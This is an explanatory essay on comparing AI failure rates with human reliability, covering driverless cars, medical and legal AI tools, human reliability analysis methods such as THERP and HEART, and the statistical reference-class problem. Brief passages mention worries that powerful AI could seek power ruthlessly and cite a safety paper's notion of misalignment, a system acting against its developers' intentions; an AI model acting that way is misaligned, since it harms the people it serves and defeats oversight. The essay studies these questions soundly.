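# Judging AI against human reliability, and the choice of reference class

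## What the argument from human reliability claims

The argument from human reliability is a way of judging an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing its failures with those of people who do the same thing. People use it both to defend and to criticise AI systems, in disputes about self-driving cars, medical chatbots and legal research tools, and in the wider dispute about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The result depends a good deal on how they count human failures and which humans they include.

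On 27 October 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi killed Kit Kat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. The New York Times reported the mourning on its front page, and some people wanted the cars off the streets. The obvious reply was that human drivers kill cats too. The Times reporter, Heather Knight, mentioned several cats that drivers had killed in the previous weeks and remarked, "None of them seemed to have prompted media coverage, shrines or meme coins." In *Death by AI* (2026), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses the episode to make a general argument. He writes that we should ask how Waymos compare with the alternatives, rather than whether they ever run over cats, since they plainly do.

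As a set of premises, the reply runs like this:

1. Humans fail at this task at rate *h*.
2. The AI system fails at it at rate *a*, and *a* is no higher than *h*.
3. The rate *h* is tolerable.
4. So the AI system is tolerable.

The first two lines of the argument are matters of measurement, and the third is a judgement about what people should tolerate. The conclusion also depends on an assumption that people who argue this way seldom state, that all that matters about the failures is how often they happen.

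### The terms, with numbers

*Reliability* is the probability that a person or system does a stated task without a stated kind of failure, under stated conditions. If a paralegal checks 1,000 citations over a few ordinary weeks and gets 4 wrong, her reliability at checking citations is 99.6% on that record. Her *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of miles, decisions, tasks or years in which a failure could have happened. The rate depends on the unit of exposure. If the 1,000 citations were spread across 50 briefs and the 4 errors were in 4 different briefs, her failure rate for the same work is 0.4% per citation and 8% per brief.

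Engineers often measure reliability by the number of *nines* in the percentage. 99.9% is three nines, or one failure in 1,000, and each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. The paralegal's reliability is two nines. A commenter on the online post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* estimated that human drivers crash very roughly once per 100,000 miles, which is five nines if each mile counts as one chance to fail. The same commenter reached about six nines by instead counting the curves and other hazards, of which there are several in each mile.

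A *reference class* is the set of cases in which someone measures how often an outcome occurs to estimate its probability in a new case. This inference is called the *statistical syllogism*: if a share *p* of class F has property G, and this case is an F, then the chance that it is G is *p*. If F is the citations the paralegal has checked and G is the ones she got wrong, then *p* is 0.4%, and so is the chance that she gets the next one wrong. But suppose the next citation is to a foreign judgment, and she got 3 of the 30 foreign judgments among her 1,000 citations wrong. Based on that class, the chance is 10%. Both frequencies are correct, and the record alone does not determine which to use. This is the *reference-class problem*, and it arises in any argument from a record of past cases, human or machine, to a new one.

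### What the premises need

Whether premise 2 holds can depend on which group of people AI is compared with. Bloom says he would "love to see studies comparing chatbots with human doctors" before anyone warns the public off medical chatbots. *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right* (Grawitch, 2026) discusses one such study, published by Takita and colleagues in 2025, in which AI diagnosed considerably worse than expert physicians and about as well, on average, as physicians still in training. Those systems are old by now, and newer ones may do better against both groups, but someone would still have to specify which doctors set *h*.

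Premise 3 rests largely on habit. People have lived with human failure rates for a long time, which is some evidence that they can bear them, but in most cases nobody examined the rate and approved it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in safety cases, the structured arguments by which engineers show that a system is acceptably safe for its purpose. It notes that developers often evaluate an AI system against a human or automated process that no one formally certified, so the argument shows only that the system is "no worse than baseline". That is a claim about marginal risk, the risk the new system adds to what was there already. If the old process was bad, a system that matches it is also bad, and premise 3 is the step where the old process would have to be checked.

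The unstated assumption about frequency came up in a Californian court in May 2025. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and a lawyer for Anthropic had asked Claude to format a citation. Fortune (2025) reported that the result had the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but a false author and title. The lawyer called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", which likens it to a mistake any tired associate might make. The judge, Susan van Keulen, saw "a world of a difference between a missed citation and hallucination generated by AI", according to Reuters, which Fortune quoted. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact.) She was comparing kinds of error and did not address how often lawyers get citations wrong.

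*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI tools, calls for measuring how often the tools are wrong on each task and how their errors differ from those humans in the field typically make. It reports two complaints from a representative of pro bono organisations, that the tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. Errors that look trustworthy are harder to catch, so even if an AI tool and a human make errors at the same rate when drafting a brief, more of the tool's errors can reach the judge.

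### Excuse, bar and existence proof

Bloom uses the comparison with human reliability to excuse AI's errors. He thinks people resist it for two bad reasons. They give too much weight to vivid cases, and their attachment to the way things are leads them to compare a new technology with perfection. To counter the second, he imagines a city where all taxis have always driven themselves and someone proposes bringing in human drivers, which would cause five extra deaths a year. He says anyone who campaigned for that would have blood on their hands. He likewise objects that a Times article that found chatbots bad at tax returns did not test a commercial tax-preparation firm alongside them.

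*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) makes a scholarly version of this argument. It criticises policymakers for comparing a world where AI carries some risk with an idealised world that has none. On transparency, it argues that nobody requires human decisions to be fully explainable, even though the human brain is also a black box and people are good at disguising their real reasons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered premise 2 for language models in the same month as the court filing. *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (Business Today, 2025), citing TechCrunch, reports his answer to a question at the company's developer event. He said that it depends on how one measures, but he suspected that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He gave no figure for either models or humans. He also partly undercut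 the unstated assumption by saying that models' errors are more surprising, since the usual checks may miss surprising errors.

In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, an article for Computer Weekly, David Hardoon (2026) starts from the same fact of human failure but reaches a rather different conclusion. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, calls humans and AI alike "fallible controllers operating inside the same feedback loops". He objects that regulators measure only one of them. Companies demand full transcripts, real-time monitoring and kill switches for AI agents in a call centre, while the people who take the same calls get an occasional quality check. His remedy is to put humans under comparable scrutiny, with fatigue monitoring, bias audits and limits on their authority, rather than to hold AI to a lower standard. He rejects the idea that a human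 in the loop makes a system safe, and one can agree with him on that without accepting premise 3.

Other people make the comparison to set a high bar. They hold that *h* is very low and *a* is well above it, so AI has far to go. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that developers often treat human performance as the gold standard, and that humans are well equipped to recover from their mistakes and learn from them. Recovery can greatly reduce the error count, since someone who slips on 5% of tasks but catches nine in ten of those slips leaves errors in only 0.5% of tasks. Business Standard's *The flaw in being flawless* says that "Human error comes with a wince", so people may notice and retrace their steps, whereas a language model can fill a gap with something plausible and carry on. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* goes further and infers human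 reliability from humanity's survival.

The excusers and the bar-setters could often agree on every figure and still disagree about how reliable people are. At one crash per 100,000 miles, a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year crashes about once a decade, which sounds very reliable. The same rate sounds much less reliable when it is described as 100 crashes a day in a city whose drivers cover 10 million miles a day.

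Another use of the comparison makes almost no use of rates and treats humans as proof that a general intelligence, a mind that can take on nearly any task, can be safe to live with. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a culture clash over this. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want.) One camp expects powerful AIs to seek power ruthlessly, while the other answers that humans and large language models (LLMs) can obviously behave otherwise. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a fictional optimist appeals to "all the evidence right in front of our eyes from humans and LLMs", but the post's author is not persuaded. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogues the arguments of sceptics about AI risk, includes a version about animals: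 horses have superhuman strength, and nobody worries about proving that they are safe.

An existence proof shows only that the share of safe general intelligences is above zero. Forecasting how a new AI system will behave requires the statistical syllogism, with "general intelligences" as class F, and the forecast then depends heavily on whether the system belongs in a class whose known members are nearly all human. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) casts doubt on this, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perceive and act in ways very unlike ours, and that humans would typically share no more of a framework for agreeing on values with AGI than with other animals. Oddly, the same paper also dismisses perfectly safe AGI as a misunderstanding of what general intelligence is, which is close to the excusing use.

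Another weakness of the human example is that people need outside constraints to be safe to live with. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute, points to "the social norms and institutional structures that make delegation to human agents tolerably safe", and says that these do not yet constrain AI systems. People took thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong, as *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* observes, and they still do not get along. It is also possible that nobody knows what makes some people trustworthy. In the discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one participant grants that we do not really know why we trust some other humans, and concludes that researchers should find out. Until they do, the human example shows that trustworthy minds are possible but gives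 little help with building one.

### Fitness, permission and catastrophe

If the premises hold in some case, people tend to conclude that the AI system is fit for a given job, that governments or employers should allow it, or that the risk of an AI catastrophe is low.

Error rates are most directly relevant to fitness for a job, but even there the tolerable rate depends on the task. A made-up citation in an exploratory memo wastes an hour, while one in a filed brief can lose the case. *From Process to Evidence* therefore recommends that users set their own threshold for each task. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) argues that what matters for public defenders is "which errors can be tolerated under what circumstances" and how to control them. Its example is video evidence. Lawyers who once had one dashcam recording to review now have twelve streams of footage, and they miss things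 when they are tired. AI also misses things, and if it misses the decisive moment on the first sweep, a lawyer can only find that out by watching the hours of video the tool was meant to spare them.

Whether to allow a technology depends on more than how often it makes errors. Bloom says his point is that adopting a technology means weighing its drawbacks against its benefits, which requires looking at the alternatives, and that he is not really arguing for driverless taxis. He counts new jobs for drivers as a possible benefit of human taxis, and also that some people find driverless ones creepy, though he thinks such benefits would have to be substantial to outweigh five deaths a year. Considerations other than errors can also favor the AI, since a chatbot that gives worse medical advice than a doctor may be worth allowing where the alternative is no advice at all.

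The inference to a low risk of catastrophe is by far the weakest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes, which come from a lack of capability or information, from misuse by people who intend harm and from misalignment, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions. The paper judges severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from the other two, and leaves mistakes out of its main programme. If that is right, most of the catastrophic risk could remain even if an AI system made fewer mistakes than any human. The main remedy for mistakes is to make systems more capable, which does not make them safer when someone uses them to cause harm.

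A separate argument for low risk also starts from human failings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls it the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, current and near-future AI poses serious dangers to society only in combination with human recklessness, complacency or malice, so there is no need to spend heavily on the dangers of superintelligence. Human failings are the source of the harm in this argument, which involves no comparison of *a* with *h*.

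A good record on ordinary tasks does not show that a system is unlikely to cause a disaster, because those tasks may offer few or no opportunities for one. Even if every task could end in disaster, the record would have to be very long. A system with a 1-in-5,000 chance of disaster on each task would still have about a 14% chance of completing 10,000 independent tasks without one.

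## How human failures are counted

Human reliability looks far higher when only the worst failures count. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, counted road deaths instead of crashes and arrived at an enormous figure for drivers. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions. That is ten nines, or 99.99999999%. (The post prints eleven. Its percentages for airline pilots and for soldiers' firearms also have one nine too many, although the fractions beside them are right.)

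The death rate comes from records, but the 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and the number of nines moves with it:

| Assumed decisions per mile | Decisions per death | Reliability per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 99.999999% (eight nines) |
| 100 | 10 billion | 99.99999999% (ten nines) |
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 99.999999999% (eleven nines) |

The drivers are equally good in all three rows. The reliability figure falls again with larger units of exposure. People who drive 10,000 miles a year average one death per 10,000 years of driving, which is four nines per year. Over fifty years of driving, the chance of a death is about 1 in 200, which is two nines.

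Vance treated other activities the same way. Airlines flew about 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic, with a handful of fatal crashes, so if each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash, the failure rate is about one in a billion. For McDonald's staff who shout racial slurs at customers, she also had to guess the number of failures. She assumed ten such incidents a year, of which one reaches the news, and with 70 million customers a day the rate is one in 2.5 billion. She called all of these rough estimates, but was confident that humans were many orders of magnitude more reliable than AI however one calculated the rates.

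The AI side of her comparison is now out of date. In 2022 she compared drivers with models that read handwritten digits with 99.9% accuracy and a text generator from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that reached about 99.997%, and she asked why Google's self-driving project had still not reached large scale after thirteen years. The comparison was also uneven at the time. Ivan Vendrov, who commented on the post, said it was unfair to compare accuracy at classifying images with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe. A model that misreads a digit has made an error without causing a death, and the equivalent for a driver would be misreading a road sign, which drivers presumably do much more often than once in 10 billion decisions.

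### Errors and accidents

Another commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They make many more decisions than that, and can usually correct a wrong one with a later one. A third, avturchin, had read somewhere that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it. If that is roughly true and the average flight lasts two hours, pilots make 800 million errors a year on Vance's 40 million flights, and only a handful of those flights end in fatal crashes.

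One could reply that correcting errors is part of driving, so a driver who drifts out of the lane and steers back has done the task. Vendrov made a similar point when he described the human ability to avoid catastrophe as acting conservatively, for example by slowing down when something ahead makes no sense. This seems right, but it means that the ten nines measure how rarely an error goes uncorrected and kills someone. They give almost no information about how often drivers make errors.

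Safety engineers estimate the error and the correction separately. They use *human reliability analysis*, which breaks a job into small actions and gives each one a *human error probability*, or failure rate per action. One version is the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. In its tables, an operator choosing a control from a row of similar ones, distinguished only by labels, picks the wrong one about 3 times in 1,000.

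Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, show the method on an emergency in which a reactor is losing coolant through a small leak. At one point the operators must respond to a falling level in a water storage tank. The calculation for that step goes as follows:

1. An operator working through a long written procedure with no boxes to tick skips any given step with probability 0.01.
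2. The emergency puts the operator under moderately high stress, which doubles this to 0.02.
3. A second operator in the control room misses the omission with probability 0.51, which leaves 0.0102.
4. A low-level alarm should remind them both. With about ten alarms sounding at once, they miss this one with probability 0.05, which leaves about 0.0005.

A stressed operator skips the step 1 time in 50, but the tank goes without a response only about 1 time in 2,000. Most of that reduction comes from the alarm. The second operator adds little because he is on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, and largely trusts the first operator's work. If the two operators made their errors independently, the second would miss only 2% of the first one's omissions, and the final figure would be about 1 in 50,000. Engineers call this link between the two operators' errors *dependence*,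 and it is also a concern when copies of one AI model check each other.

The control-room part of the procedure has 27 possible errors. The analyst responsible for the plant's systems judged that 16 of them would not make the system fail, even if nobody caught them. Two more went to a separate analysis. The remaining nine gave a failure probability of about 7%, even with the alarm. That is the probability of failure once a leak has started, so the analysts would have to multiply it by the frequency of leaks to get the frequency of accidents.

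The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) works with broader tasks. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe its nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and its 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. It is about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and only 1.4 for boredom. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect is present and calculates:

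error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

The formula has one bracket for each condition. The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011) applies HEART to a crane crew moving a container over a production area, where a dropped load could release flammable gas. The nominal error probability for such a task is 0.003. The analysts thought the crew would be short of time, though not extremely so, and used a factor of 6, which the formula gives for a proportion of one half: (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The error probability is then 0.003 × 6 = 0.018, or 18 errors in 1,000 lifts. High emotional stress would add a second bracket. Bell and Williams recommend raising its maximum multiplier from 1.3 to 2, and at that maximum the crew would make 36 errors in 1,000 lifts.

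The analysts found even 18 errors unacceptable for so critical a task, but not every error leads to a dropped load. If someone picks a sling that is too weak, the mistake can still be caught when a supervisor checks the equipment and signs for it, or when the crew first raises the load half a metre to see whether it hangs level. The Energy Institute quotes a THERP value of around 0.05 for failing to do a check correctly. At that rate, one independent check would reduce 18 uncaught errors to about 1. Other errors, such as moving the crane so fast that the load hits the pipework, cannot be undone, so the site relies on prevention and has the supervisor keep the key that limits the crane's speed.

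All of these probabilities are rough. Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that its uncertainty ranges rest on judgement. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers to check HEART and found only a few quantitative studies of stress. HEART can even produce probabilities above 1. A complex task has a nominal error probability of 0.16, and extreme time pressure raises that to 1.76, which analysts have to treat as certain failure. The methods are probably better at showing which of two ways of doing a job is safer than at measuring how reliable either one is.

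Hospital researchers have counted errors directly, and they also found many more errors than disasters. *Critical events in intensive care unit* reports a study by Donchin and colleagues that found 1.7 errors per patient per day among 178 actions. That is just under 1% per action, close to the nuclear handbook's figure for a skipped step. If nobody had corrected them, 29% of the errors could have caused serious harm or death, or about one such error per patient every two days. The Critical Care Safety Study of 2005 counted both serious errors and actual harm. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines, gives the study's results as 149.7 serious errors and 36.2 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, or about four serious errors for each preventable injury.

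Error counts depend heavily on how closely people look for errors. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* warns that studies define errors differently, which makes their rates hard to compare, and mentions one study in which bedside observers recorded one error for every five doses of medication. Deaths are much harder to overlook, which is a good reason to use them in statistics, but using them means that estimates like Vance's start from the one kind of failure that all the corrections have already made less common.

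Accident reports that blame human error don't show that people are unreliable. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, report that human failure is blamed for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, and that the US road safety agency attributes 94% of crashes to driver error. These are shares of accidents, not failure rates, because they don't account for how often people had the chance to fail. If drivers made one fatal error in 10 billion decisions and cars and roads never failed, human error would account for 100% of road deaths. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the label "human error" tends to hide earlier causes. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, the operators made errors while relying on a control panel that gave unclear signals.

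### Roads, tools and the choice of jobs

Drivers also owe some of their reliability to other people's work. A commenter called RedMan said engineers deserve credit for a century of designing roads and vehicles that make crashes easier to avoid and less deadly, though he could not say how many of the nines they accounted for. Another, romeostevensit, gave the steering wheel as an example. Joysticks allow more precise steering, but people using them in tests crashed more because it was easier to give an extreme input by accident.

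A commenter named Unnamed made the same point about surgery, which used to be much deadlier. Surgeons today have better tools, training and procedures, so the low death rate is not inherent to humans as agents. JBlack replied that this may not matter. Nobody claims that a person from 20,000 BC would make a good brain surgeon, and if people can use the accumulated procedures and AI systems cannot, then people are still more reliable and should probably keep the job. This is a convincing answer to the question of whom to hire. It gives much less support to the claim in the title of Vance's post, which is about humans as agents, because on JBlack's account a good part of the reliability comes from what surgeons have learned to use.

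Bucky went further and doubted the choice of examples: "Humans are very reliable agents for tasks which humans are very reliable for." If people had been bad at driving or surgery, those tasks would not exist, or would exist in a less demanding form. According to dadadarren, everyday jobs have also changed to suit the mistakes people make. Early nuclear power and space flight had several catastrophes that began with human error, and engineers then altered the work so that the same errors did less damage. Today's jobs are therefore a sample that favours humans. An AI system in one of these jobs will make mistakes that nobody designed the job to tolerate, and, as a further commenter added, people do not notice when it avoids mistakes they would have made.

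Practice can make people reliable at many tasks, including ones they did not evolve to do, such as flying an airliner. That is some reason to think the sample of driving, surgery and flying is not so special. But practice does not enable people to multiply long numbers in their heads all day without error, and machines took over that work long ago. The selection of tasks has little effect on a comparison at driving, because driving is the job that needs doing, whatever its history. It does weaken the inference from driving, surgery and flying to a general claim that humans are reliable and AI is not.

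### Accidental and intentional failure

Vance compared about 500 accidental gun deaths a year in the United States with 10 billion rounds of ammunition sold, or one death per 20 million rounds. The commenter gwern pointed out that guns look this safe only if one leaves out suicides and homicides. Passengers die whether a pilot deliberately flies into a mountain or ice on the wings brings the plane down, so anyone concerned with bad outcomes ought to count both deliberate and accidental deaths.

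Vance answered that intentional murder seems analogous to misalignment rather than error, and that suicides barely change the figures even if they count, because the exposure is so large. She assumed one impulsive suicide a year per 20,000 people, supposed that 40% of people have the means at hand, and treated every waking minute as a decision, which gives a rate of about one in 3 billion. Steven Weiss objected that people do not face this decision every minute; the thought comes when things are very bad, and can then last for hours or days. If each person with the means faced the decision once a year, the same assumptions would give a rate of one in 8,000. Her figure for pilots is more reliable because it is based on flights, which airlines record. There were eight suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them doubtful cases, out of roughly a billion flights.

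The first answer is the better one, and safety engineers make much the same distinction. Bell and Swain leave out "malevolent behavior" such as sabotage and assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be its best interests. They do allow for staff who deliberately depart from a procedure because they think their own way is safer or more efficient. HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, a guide that draws on material from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that deliberate violations are rarely malicious and usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. Violations without malice can still be as bad as sabotage. Xiao and colleagues write that the operators at Chernobyl violated safety protocols and misjudged how stable the reactor was.

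Estimates of human reliability leave out intentional harm. That makes sense for measuring how often a well-meaning operator turns the wrong switch, but it is a serious omission if someone then uses the number in an argument about AI catastrophe. According to Google DeepMind's safety paper, the more likely sources of severe harm are misuse and misalignment, whose human counterparts are intentional acts such as murder and sabotage.

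### A person, a person within a system, or the system

The handbook's 1 in 100 for a skipped step comes closest to measuring a person, although it assumes a trained operator, a reasonably comfortable control room and average management. The 1 in 2,000 for the water tank measures a person within a system that includes a half-attentive colleague and an alarm. One road death per 100 million miles measures the whole system, including the other drivers, the cars and the roads, so dividing it by the number of decisions drivers make still does not measure the driver alone.

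Cosmetic operations on healthy patients kill about 1 in 300,000. Vance supposed that a typical procedure contains 200 chances to kill the patient, and concluded that an AI surgeon would need a reliability of at least 99.999998% at each one. But the death rate also depends on the anaesthetist, nurses, monitors and careful choice of patients. An AI system that took over only the surgeon's part would have the same people and equipment around it, so it could match the death rate while making slips as often as the surgeon does, provided that the team caught them as readily and that they did no more damage. If AI replaced the whole team, it would have to match the rate of one death in 300,000 operations, and there would be no need to guess how many decisions an operation contains.

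## Why the choice of comparison group has no automatic answer

The paralegal's foreign judgments were all among her 1,000 citations, so one of her two reference classes lay inside the other. The choice is harder when two classes only overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon has done 2,000 operations of one kind and that 40 of the patients had a serious complication. Her hospital is thinking of buying a robot that does the operation on its own, with a complication rate of 4%. The next patient is 84 and will have keyhole surgery. The surgeon's record looks like this:

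| Patients | Operations | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Over 80 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Keyhole surgery | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Over 80 and keyhole surgery | 20 | unknown | unknown |

The surgeon does better than the robot on her whole record and on her keyhole operations, but worse on patients over 80. The robot's 4% also comes from some mixture of patients, so the hospital has the same problem with the robot.

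The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He pointed out that any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. One could estimate it from the survival rate of fifty-year-old Englishmen or from that of people with consumption, since Smith belongs to both groups.

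The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, recommended in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates this rule with a neighbour's dachshund, Flint. Someone judging whether Flint has fleas should use the rate of fleas among dachshunds, if they know it, rather than the rate among all dogs.

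The rule often works well. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell an incident at a Washington club, where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants but few of the members were black, and every attendant wore a uniform. If she had considered his clothes as well as his race, she would have known that he was a member or a guest.

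### Why the narrowest class is not enough

The hospital has no statistics on patients over 80 who have keyhole surgery. It has statistics on each group separately, but neither group contains the other, so neither is narrower. Reichenbach advised making no judgement about the probability in such cases. This prevents unjustified beliefs, but the hospital still has to decide who operates. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between the two known rates, here 1% and 8%. The robot's 4% falls inside that range, so the hospital still doesn't know whether the robot or the human surgeon is safer.

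The true rate may also lie outside the range. The 300 keyhole patients had 3 complications, and anywhere from none to all 3 could have occurred among the 20 older patients. The surgeon's rate for those 20 is therefore 0%, 5%, 10% or 15%, three of which are outside the range. Keyhole surgery could well be safer for most people but more dangerous for the very old.

Occasionally the totals for the wider classes settle an individual case. Roth and Tolbert discuss a rodeo with 1,000 people in the audience, of whom only 10 paid. The audience included 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay seems to be 99% if he is classed as an audience member, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. But these numbers imply that he paid. Nine of the 10 people who paid were scouts and 2 were Canadians, so at least one was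 both, and that can only be Alfred. With slightly different numbers, there would be no such proof.

Suppose the hospital looks up the 20 older keyhole patients and finds that none had a complication. Under Reichenbach's rule, the surgeon's failure rate would be 0%, if 20 operations count as reliable statistics. But a surgeon with a true rate of 8% would have no complications in 20 such operations about 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would have none about 82% of the time. At 95% confidence, the clean record rules out only rates above about 14%. Narrowing the class further increases the uncertainty because fewer patients remain. Perhaps only 3 of the 20 had diabetes, and none of those 3 had also had a heart attack. The narrowest class contains only the next patient, and its rate will be either 0% or 100%.

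The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a way to stop small classes from misleading people. As Thorn describes it, a narrower class does not override a wider one if the narrower class's plausible range contains the wider class's range. The range for the 20 patients runs from 0% to 14% and contains both 1% and 8%, so Kyburg's condition lets the hospital ignore the clean record. That still leaves the hospital with two wider classes that disagree. Thorn also argues that the condition is too permissive, because it allows some inferences that evidence about a narrower class should block.

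Kyburg was also the first to notice that people can build a class to give any answer they like. Take the surgeon's 40 patients who had complications and add the next patient. At least 40 of these 41 people, or nearly 98%, have a complication, and the class is much narrower than her whole record. No sensible person would use this class, so a rule that prefers narrow classes needs a way to exclude it. Thorn says that theories since Reichenbach have put off this problem by appealing to an unexplained idea of which properties are suitable.

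Less obvious versions come up easily in arguments about AI. If someone compares a chatbot with competent doctors, and counts a doctor as competent only when she gets the diagnosis right, the human baseline is perfect by definition.

### Whether another theory of probability helps

The problem of choosing a comparison group extends beyond *frequentism*, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the main alternatives face their own forms of it. The classical theory defines a probability as a share of equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the cases. The logical theory defines it as the support that evidence gives to a conclusion, and different evidence about the same patient gives different support. The propensity theory defines it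 as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and "surgeon with an old patient" is a different set-up from "surgeon doing keyhole surgery". Subjectivists define it as someone's degree of belief, but if that belief has to match known frequencies, someone must still choose which frequencies to use.

Some versions of these theories seem to avoid this problem. A subjectivist who asks only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other never has to choose a reference class. But then they cannot object if the hospital believes that the surgeon's risk is 60%. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. This is a serious weakness, since the patient wants to know the risk in order to decide whether to have the operation.

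Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which number is *the* probability of a complication. His answer is that there is no such number, because a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually define the conditional probability of A given B from unconditional ones:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek takes conditional probability as basic instead. "The probability that she has a complication" is then incomplete, like "the distance to Paris" with no starting point. The probability is 8% given that she is over 80 and 1% given that the surgery is keyhole, and these statements don't contradict each other.

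Hájek concedes that we still face the epistemological problem of which of these conditional probabilities to rely on. Ideally the hospital would use the probability given everything it knows about the patient, but it has no record to estimate that from.

Thorn is less pessimistic. He says that people who call the problem decisive usually only describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about inferring single cases from frequencies depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. He may be right, but someone still has to supply a better version.

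### Remedies and their limits

Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes is intuitive, but few people had explained why anyone should accept it. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, explains why for cases where the relevant frequencies are available. He shows that no other principled policy yields more accurate probabilities under any *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts that rewards people most for stating what they really believe.

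Squared error is one such rule. If the hospital predicts a 2% risk for each of the surgeon's 2,000 patients, the average squared error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If it predicts 8% for the 200 patients over 80 and 1.33% for the rest, the error falls to 0.0192. The improvement is small because most of the patients are under 80, but the forecast for the older ones is four times as high as before.

The rate for the narrow class is often unavailable. Thorn (2017) responds that one can often estimate it from a wider class and use the estimate. Before the hospital looked up the 20 older keyhole patients, this method would have estimated their rate at 8% from their age and 1% from their type of surgery, so it doesn't help much when two wider classes overlap. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn takes up that case separately and argues, against Reichenbach, that one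 can draw an inference there too.

The problem matters in court. The heroin smuggler Charles Shonubi was arrested at JFK Airport in New York in 1991, and his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when nobody caught him. Prosecutors estimated those amounts from what was found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport over the same period. Nationality and airport were not obviously the right properties to match, and the choice could affect how long he spent in prison. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) lists other uses of statistics in court, such as estimating the value of damaged property or the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend.

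*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) draws on *model selection*, the branch of statistics for choosing between simpler and more complicated descriptions of the same data. Dividing a record into more classes, each with its own rate, never worsens the fit to past data, so statisticians subtract a penalty for each extra rate. Under one standard rule, the Akaike information criterion, an extra rate is justified if it raises the fit by more than 2 points, where the fit is twice the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the rates make the data. Giving the surgeon's patients over 80 their own rate raises the fit by about 26 points, so the hospital should clearly treat them separately.

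The 20 older keyhole patients are a harder case. Giving them their own rate of 0% raises the fit by about 3.5 points, which is enough under the Akaike criterion. Another standard rule, the Bayesian information criterion, requires more than 5 points in a group of 200 patients and would reject the division. A court that used model selection would therefore have to choose a penalty, but that is a narrower choice than picking any class, and each side would have to show that its class improves the fit enough to justify using it. The method also works only for recorded properties.

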